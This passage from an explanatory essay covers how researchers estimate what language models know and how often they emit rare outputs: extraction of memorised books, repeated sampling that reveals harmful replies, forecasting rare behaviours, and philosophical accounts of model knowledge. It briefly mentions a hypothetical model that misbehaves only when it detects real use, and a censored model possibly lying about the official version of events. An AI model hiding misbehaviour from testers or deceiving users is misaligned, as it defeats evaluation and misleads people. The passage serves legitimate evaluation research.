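Many services also run a separate filter that checks a reply before the user sees it. If the filter stops 99% of the replies that name Hu, users see one hundredth as many. Forced scoring doesn't measure this reduction, because the filter isn't part of the model. A filter that looks for particular sentences would also let other wordings through.

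### Memorised passages from books

Researchers studying copyright have used forced scoring to calculate how often a model would reproduce a text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one about every 10 characters. The extraction probability is the chance that a model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, generates the next 50 exactly.

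They calculated it in a single pass, without generating anything. For exact text, this gives the same answer as repeated sampling, because each token's probability depends on the same preceding text whether the model generates the passage or is scored on it. With the sampling settings applied, the product of the token probabilities is the share of a very large number of attempts that would reproduce the passage. This calculation doesn't work for "any reply that states the fact", because many different token sequences could state it.

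Cooper and colleagues used top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001. That is a high bar for 50 tokens, since it requires a typical probability of 0.87 at every step. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table gives the share of a book's text that lies within targets at or above each probability:

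| Model and book | At least 0.01 | At least 0.1 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Averages hide how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but it could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the few tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D". To produce the book, the researchers searched for highly probable text instead of sampling randomly, and inserted the chapter headings themselves.

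To check that high probabilities meant memorisation, the researchers scored four books published after the Llama models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these books, no other passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵.

Like the 0.6 for Hu Yaobang, these probabilities apply only after someone has supplied the opening. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. A user who doesn't own the book can't supply such openings and may never reach these passages.

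### Repeated tries

If a text has probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage at the threshold probability of 0.001 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tries. The sentence about Hu Yaobang has a probability of six in a billion, so its chance of appearing at least once is 0.6% in a million replies to the question and 99.8% in a billion.

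Angell and colleagues showed that testing one reply per request can miss much of a model's harmful output. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automated judge labelled the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even for a model that never complied. Still, the models clearly gave harmful replies to more requests than greedy decoding revealed.

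A text can also leave clear evidence in the weights even when it is far too improbable to appear in the model's output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a later book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than any passage in the newer one, excluding quotations the model could have read elsewhere. This is good evidence of memorisation, but the cut-off probability was only about 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 tries a second, producing a passage with that probability with 95% confidence would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was extractable in 100,000 tries with the same confidence.

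A model can also produce short texts without having memorised them. In the same paper, when the target was 10 tokens long, OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages from articles written after its training. A name is even shorter, so producing one is weak evidence of memorisation unless the tester compares it with foils.

### Forecasting from a small test

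A developer can test a few thousand questions before release, but users may ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave across the larger number. They define a question's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how the highest value grows as the number of questions increases.

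Their method takes the ten highest values in the test and assumes that −ln *p* for the riskiest question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest question | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

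The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 questions, and the other two are the method's extrapolations. No question in the test was likely to cause a visible failure, but the method forecasts that among 100,000 questions, one could cause a failure about once in 12 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. They used two Claude models, now long out of date, and the corresponding base models. In most experiments they used forced scoring on one fixed answer, which let them work out the true values with little computation. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

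The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values. The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 questions to 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts give false reassurance. When the test had 1,000 questions, forecasts of the chance that the fixed answer would appear at least once, given one reply per question, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude.

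The researchers also forecast the probability of a single informative keyword given the words before it, which is what a test sentence measures. They note that this probability applies to a user who can write the start of the model's reply. To allow for other wordings, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 questions and counted those containing the keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 0.5 in 75% of cases, which is encouraging, although a reply can contain the keyword and still be wrong.

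The main weakness of these forecasts is that the test questions and the "deployment" questions came from the same source. In real use, people change their questions when a model refuses, and new kinds of users arrive. The largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many questions as the test, well short of billions.

Later methods take less computation to estimate the probability for each question. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to comply more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered version gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate for the original is then 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. They use forced scoring to calculate the ratio for each reply. They could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples, but the method requires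 access to the weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead, repeatedly shifting the sampling toward partial replies that seem most likely to lead to the rare event.

### Events too rare to sample

All these methods work best when someone can find at least one example of the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center has studied what to do when nobody can. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimate how often a random input makes a model pick a particular next token. Only the input varies, because the model always picks its most probable next token.

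The researchers tested three very small models on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code. The tokens they chose had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

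One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and adjusts its estimate to account for the search, much as Angell and colleagues do with replies. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the token. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns a few tens of thousands of samples into billions of artificial ones.

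Searching gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because searching can fail. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash, finding an input that gives a particular output would be infeasible, but estimating that output's probability would be easy because hashes behave like random numbers. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions a model that behaves badly only when it detects real use, and testers might never find what triggers that behavior.

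These results are far from measuring whether a chatbot will reveal a fact. The inputs were mostly meaningless strings, and the outputs were single tokens, which a developer could block with a filter. The distinction between a probability over replies to one question and a probability over all the questions a model might receive is still useful to testers, because a model that looks safe on the first measure may not be safe on the second.

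### Hosted models and published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the chat format, the sampling settings and the filters, and can change them after a problem. To decide whether the service is safe enough, it needs to know how often harmful replies reach users. It can estimate this by adding up the probability of such replies over wordings and questions, then multiplying the total by the number of conversations. Six cases in a billion may be acceptable for a minor error, but if a single case would be a disaster, the expected number of cases has to be far below one.

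Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters, change the sampling settings, write the start of the reply or train the model further. The opening's probability of 10⁻⁸ then offers little protection, and the target's probability of 0.6 matters much more. Developers deciding whether to publish therefore need evidence about what the weights contain, which they can get by comparing the target with foils, comparing the model with reference models and training it further. Anyone claiming that unlearning has removed a fact needs the same evidence, even for a hosted model.

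Copyright law raises both questions. Cooper and colleagues explain in the 2025 book study that a court may have to decide whether the model itself counts as a copy of a book, which depends on what its weights contain. The court may also have to decide separately whether the model's replies infringe, which depends partly on how easily users can get the text. They estimate that people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B at least a million times. If a court treated the model as a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could count as distributing the book, even if no one prompted the model to recite it.

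If a hosted service lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply or train their own version, the provider can't rely on the model being unlikely to write that beginning itself. Thieves could also steal the weights, so a company with a dangerous model needs to know what the model contains even if it never plans to publish the weights.

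## Whether probability on a completion counts as knowledge

Suppose a censored model refuses every question about what set off the Tiananmen Square protests, but gives "Hu Yaobang" a much higher probability than any foil in a plain-text sentence. A tester who concludes that the model knows the answer is relying on an argument like this:

1. The model reliably prefers the true completion to its rivals.
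2. The preference comes from information the model learned about the fact.
3. Refusal only blocks the expression of that information.
4. Therefore, the model knows the fact.

Experiments can support the first three claims. The conclusion also needs the premise that anything meeting those conditions has knowledge, and philosophers don't agree on such a premise even for people.

### Reliable preference and luck

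Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared philosophers' definitions of knowledge with how researchers use the word for language models. By their definition, a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. The comparison is needed because most models give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. A name with a probability of 0.15 can therefore count as a belief if the next most likely name has 0.001, but a name with 0.40 can't if another has 0.45.

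The first premise therefore depends on the foils. A model that ranks Hu above Zhou Enlai but not above Deng Xiaoping would pass a test that used Zhou as the foil and fail one that used Deng. The premise also depends on the wording. Fierro and colleagues point out that tests like LAMA credit a model with a fact if it succeeds on one wording, although the same model might name Berlin as Germany's capital in one sentence and Hamburg in another. A ranking is reliable only if it holds across most of the paraphrases the tester chose in advance, against the hardest foils available.

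The second premise rules out luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* sets out the traditional view, on which a true belief without good support is no better than a lucky guess. Edmund Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that even good support isn't always enough for knowledge. In Fierro and colleagues' version of the problem, John sees an animal in a field and concludes that the field contains a sheep. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight. John has a reason for his belief, but it is true only by accident.

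A language model could be right by accident in the same way. Suppose its training text contained a garbled story in which Hu was a student leader who died in a clash on the square. The model would give his name a higher probability than every foil in every paraphrase, but it would have learned to do so from a false story. To detect this, a tester can score related facts. After "Hu Yaobang died at the age of", a model that has learned the true account should give "73" a higher probability than "21".

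### Refusal as a mask

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when someone drops it. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's disposition to break, whereas toughening the glass would remove it. According to the third premise, refusal training is like the foam. Unlearning, if it works, would be like toughening the glass. "It would answer if you asked" is therefore a poor definition of knowing something, since by the same reasoning the packed glass would not be fragile.

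One objection is that refusal training changes the model's own weights, whereas foam is separate from the glass. The training may therefore have replaced one disposition with another instead of covering it up. But a mask can be part of the object whose disposition it hides. A gun with its safety catch on doesn't fire, but it still works, because releasing the catch adds nothing to the firing mechanism. The test for a model is whether removing the obstacle also supplies any of the missing information. Casademunt and colleagues trained a censored Qwen model on unrelated questions, which supplied none, and it then revealed many more facts. Training it on articles about the protests might instead have taught it those facts.

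The test needs this limit on what the tester may change because, with enough training, almost any model will state almost any fact. Unless the tester rules out changes that teach the answer, "it would say so if nothing prevented it" is trivially true.

The third premise can also be partly true. If refusal training lowered the name's probability in plain text as well as in chat, it did more than stop the model from expressing what it knows, even if some of the information remains in the weights.

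### Capability as success when trying

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. On this view, a refusal doesn't count against a model's capability, because the model isn't trying to answer. Similarly, a pianist who declines to play hasn't shown that she can't.

The word "tried" is difficult to apply because it is disputed whether language models have intentions. A tester could count any reply that offers an answer as an attempt, then measure how often attempts succeed. This would overstate the capability of a model that attempts only the questions it finds easy, and understate that of a censored model that repeats the official version of events, since those replies look like failed attempts. Training a copy of the model to answer honestly is a better approximation of trying, as long as the training doesn't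 teach it the facts.

In forced scoring, the tester writes the sentence, so the model isn't attempting to answer. A high score is evidence that the model has something it would need to answer, but it isn't an example of the model answering correctly.

A formula from educational testing makes the relationship between refusal and capability more precise. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability for AI evaluation, describes models in which each question requires certain skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. In the usual case,

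P(correct) = 1 − s if the test-taker has the required skills, and g if not

where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess. Refusal acts like a very high slip rate. If a model knows an answer but refuses 99% of the time, its chance of answering correctly is 0.01. A model without the fact might also guess correctly 1% of the time, and the answers alone could not tell the two apart. Multiple choice lowers *s* but raises *g* to 0.25. A well-designed test sentence lowers *s* without giving the answer away, which would raise *g*.

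### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions to language models. All of them except Williamson's also require the claim to be true:

| Definition | A model knows a claim if |
|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | it believes the claim and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | it believes the claim, and sound reasoning or its training data supports the belief |
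| Knowledge as a basic concept (Williamson) | the claim is in its store of knowledge, which on one reading means that it asserts the claim |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | it believes the claim purely because it aims at the truth |
| Useful prediction (Austin) | it believes the claim, and the belief probably leads to other correct and relevant predictions |

They tested several of these definitions on the claim that platypuses are mammals, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model agreed with the claim and said that platypuses have fur. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals. By the first definition, the model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by the second definition, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation, and by the fifth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly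 all mammals.

The first definition is too strict to be a practical test. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalisation with exceptions. Nobody believes every logical consequence of what they believe, so by this standard people would know very little. Testers can still apply the definition loosely, by checking a few simple consequences of a fact as well as the fact itself.

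Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition of knowledge among philosophers; 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. It is also one of the hardest to test, because nobody has established what it would take for a model to aim at the truth. When asked whether language models know things, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were about evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups said that language models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

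### Whether a probability is a degree of confidence

Most of these definitions require belief, so it matters whether a token probability measures belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that it does. A degree of confidence, or credence, applies to a proposition, such as that Hu's death set off the protests, whereas a model's output probabilities apply to tokens. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting token probabilities into credences when a model answers a yes-or-no question, and reject all of them.

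The table applies the rules to invented probabilities for the question "Did Hu Yaobang's death set off the protests?" The second model refuses 90% of the time but is otherwise identical to the first.

| | Willing model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "Correct" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "Probably" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Start of a refusal | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.01 |
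| **Rule 1:** the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Rule 2:** "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| **Rule 3:** rule 2 divided by all yes and no answers | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first rule ignores other ways of agreeing. The second includes them, but probability on irrelevant tokens then lowers the model's supposed confidence. Refusal is an extreme example, since it makes the second model look almost certain that the claim is false. The third rule, which resembles P(True), corrects for refusal but leaves out "Probably". Keeling and Street argue that words such as "probably" and "unsure" express real attitudes to the claim, and that there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Any rule also has to handle rewording, because a model can give different probabilities when asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that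 Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though both questions are about the same proposition.

These objections are convincing against a tester who reports that a model is 86% confident. They have less force against the first premise, which only needs completions to be ranked by probability. A tester can report that the true name is more probable than four foils in nine out of ten paraphrases without putting a number on the model's confidence. Still, such a ranking isn't necessarily a belief. Keeling and Street make a similar point about internal probes that can tell true statements from false ones. These probes show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but a model with desires that happened to correlate with the truth would give the same result. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive.

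### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's internal activations instead of its output. They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right about settled facts that the model has had a chance to learn. This isn't sufficient by itself, because other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth on such facts.
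- **Coherence.** It should give the same verdict when a sentence is reworded and the opposite verdict when it is negated. This isn't sufficient either, since "true and easy to verify" can be as coherent as "true".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein include this partly because a representation that works differently for every subject would be of little use to researchers.
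- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing output. If researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

The criteria work best together. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that matched truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

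Forced scoring provides some evidence on the first two criteria, through control sentences, paraphrases and related facts. It provides much less evidence on uniformity, because the score that works best varies with the type of fact, and it can't establish use. The score doesn't show whether the high probability for "Hu" came from a representation of the truth or from a familiar sequence of words.

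### Whether a language model can believe anything

Some sceptics argue that looking for beliefs in a language model is a mistake, because the model only predicts which words come next and so has no need for a picture of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced animals that track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them survive. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

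Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, support this reply with experiments on a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the model's activations to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed to match. The model had apparently learned to represent a board it was never shown because this helped it predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the evidence isn't decisive. Later work suggests that the model predicted moves using thousands of narrow rules, and Othello's rules are more like a grammar than like knowledge of the physical world.

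Another objection is that words mean nothing to a system that has only ever encountered words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause text about cats, so a causal chain connects the animals to the model. For facts like the one about Hu, the objection would also imply that most people who know of him lack knowledge, because they have only read or heard about him. A sceptic can respond that readers have at least seen people, funerals and crowds. Many current models also process images, which weakens the objection further.

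Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt can change what a model does, whereas a person's beliefs should survive a change of wording. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but not always say what it believes.

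Both replies make it harder to test a refusing model. If every conversation creates a separate agent, a test in plain text doesn't show what the chat assistant believes. If any mismatch between a model's words and its supposed beliefs can be explained as concealment, nothing the model writes could count against the belief, so the second reply needs independent evidence, such as the results of further training on unrelated questions.

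Distinguishing two kinds of belief helps with the first difficulty. People hold dispositional beliefs even when asleep, while occurrent beliefs are those they are thinking about now. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights would store dispositional beliefs and its activations would carry occurrent ones. The plain-text test and the chat assistant use the same weights, so the test can provide evidence about what those weights store, even if the model behaves differently in the two settings.

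### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

If knowledge doesn't require belief, many of these doubts matter less. The philosopher Colin Radford made the best-known case for this view in 1966. *Knowing That P Without Believing that P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2013) describes his example of a student called Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he feels he is guessing but gets many of them right. Radford found it plausible that Jean knew the queen died in 1603 without believing it.

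The standard response is to deny that Jean's is a clear case of knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel defend the possibility of knowledge without belief with five examples and evidence that other people share their intuitions. If they are right, a model could know a fact even if nothing in it amounts to confidence. A model that says it doesn't know an answer, then answers correctly when a second prompt rules out that reply, looks a lot like Jean.

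The comparison is weaker for forced scoring, because Jean comes up with "1603" himself, whereas the tester supplies "Hu Yaobang" and reads the probability the model gives it. Jean's case also depends on his getting many dates right, since a single correct date could be luck. A tester needs many facts for the same reason.

### Knowing a fact and knowing how

All the definitions so far concern knowing that something is true. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished this from knowing how to do something. A model may predict every ingredient and temperature in a sourdough recipe without being able to help someone whose dough hasn't risen. Helping them requires working out what went wrong, asking sensible questions and adapting the instructions. No single target in a test sentence measures that ability.

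A model can have some skill in using grammar without being able to report it reliably. Some of the models that Hu and Levy tested gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones but did poorly when asked which sentence was better.

Some philosophers argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Even if they are right, a tester can't assume that a model with the individual facts also has the skill. For dangerous subjects, the skill is often what would make a model useful to someone with bad intentions, so testers should follow a high score on facts with tests of practical tasks.

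### Three difficult cases

#### A biography the model can only recite

In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in that order. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

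The models had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But when each person had only one biography, a model answered just 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. Larger models and more training didn't solve the problem. When each person had five differently worded biographies, with the sentences in varying order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

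Allen-Zhu and Li investigated what had gone wrong by using a probe to predict each person's employer from the model's activations at several points in the biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 100%. The model seemed to use all the earlier details together as a cue, as if a birthday in October 1996 and a degree from MIT implied a job at Meta.

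If a tester prompted the model with the start of the biography, the correct employer would score far above any wrong one. After a short prompt such as "Anya Briar Forger worked at", it would probably score little higher than the others. Real facts usually appear in many wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others. A high probability is therefore most likely to mislead a tester when a fact appears in only one fixed text.

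This failure can look like refusal, because the model predicts the answer in one setting and doesn't give it in another. Further training distinguishes the two. The censored Qwen model gave withheld facts after training on unrelated questions, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models still failed after learning to answer other questions of the same kind, so they lacked the ability to answer.

#### A fact available in one direction

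Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They presented each fact in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. The largest model then answered questions with these accuracies:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
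|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

They also, in effect, ran forced scoring with one foil. After a prompt containing the description, they compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no detectable difference across 30 pairs and three training runs for each model size. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a very small preference for the correct name, but it is strong evidence against a hidden preference large enough to be of practical use.

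Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. GPT-4 could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so the models' logic wasn't at fault. Privacy training might have made GPT-4 avoid some answers, so they repeated the test on base models without such training, and the gap remained.

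Whether a model fails on reversed questions depends on how developers train it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy of about 80% on one reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements on reversed questions from also training on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. For an ordinary model, a tester should score a fact in both directions and shouldn't treat failure in one as evidence that the model never learned it.

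#### An answer recognised but never written

In the third case, from *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. These models weren't refusing. Unlike Jean, who produces the right answer without feeling confident, they seem to have an internal sign of the right answer but don't produce it.

### How the accounts judge the cases

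| Account | Recited biography | One-directional fact | Recognised but never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Not known, because the model misses simple consequences | Not known, because the reversed claim follows from it | Known only if the ranking counts as belief and fits the model's other beliefs |
| Justified true belief | Known when the original text comes first | Known in the learned direction | Known only if the ranking counts as belief and has support |
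| Knowledge as assertion | Known when the model recites it | Known in the learned direction | Not known |
| Intellectual virtue | Not known, because irrelevant details produce the answer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Useful prediction | Not known | Known if reversed questions aren't relevant | Doubtful |
| Belief-like representation | Fails on coherence | Partly coherent | Depends on whether the model uses the signal |
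| Capability | Can recite, can't answer | Can answer in one direction | Can't write it, may be able to pick it from a list |

Some of these conclusions count against the definitions. Fierro and colleagues allow a model's belief to be justified by training data that clearly states the claim. A memorised biography meets this condition, although the model can't use the information in it. The true-belief definition is instead too strict. "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "the director is Daphne Barrington" state the same fact, so a model that fails the reversed question doesn't know the fact at all under this definition. This seems wrong if the model always answers correctly when the question follows the familiar order.

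The one-directional case also illustrates Keeling and Street's objection. If a token probability were a degree of confidence, the model would be both confident and completely unsure of the same proposition, depending on which half of the sentence came first.

Whether a model knows an answer that it recognises but never writes depends mostly on whether it uses that information. Suppose researchers edit the activations that the probe reads, so that they favour "BMW" over "Volvo Buses". If the model then picks a different answer from a list, the signal guides at least some of its behaviour and can reasonably be called a belief. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use, and calling it the model's knowledge would be misleading.

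Treating knowledge as capability is the most useful approach because a tester can measure reciting, answering, reversing and choosing separately instead of giving a single yes or no.

### Whether a safety tester needs the word

For most decisions, a tester can report what the model did without claiming that it "knows" something. "The true name was more probable than all four false names in nine of ten paraphrases of the prompt, and a copy of the model trained on unrelated questions then stated it" is more informative than "the model knows", and it remains true whichever definition of knowledge is right. A developer can decide whether to publish a model's weights without settling whether the model has beliefs.

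The word "knows" can also mislead readers. People who hear that a model knows chemistry will probably assume that it can explain, combine and apply what it has learned, but a test sentence may show only that it can complete a phrase. In that case, it is safer to say that "the model has information that favours the true completion". If the model also answers related and reversed questions and uses the fact in a practical task, "knows" is a reasonable shorthand that will mislead few readers.

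The question of belief is harder to avoid when someone accuses a model of lying. A plain refusal contains no claim about the protests, so it can't be a lie about them. But a censored model that states the official version might be lying, or it might have learned that version as the truth. A higher probability for the true account in plain text doesn't settle this, because the model could be predicting how that kind of article usually continues. To support the accusation, researchers need evidence that a representation of the true account is active while the model writes the false one, and that changing this representation would change the model's answer.
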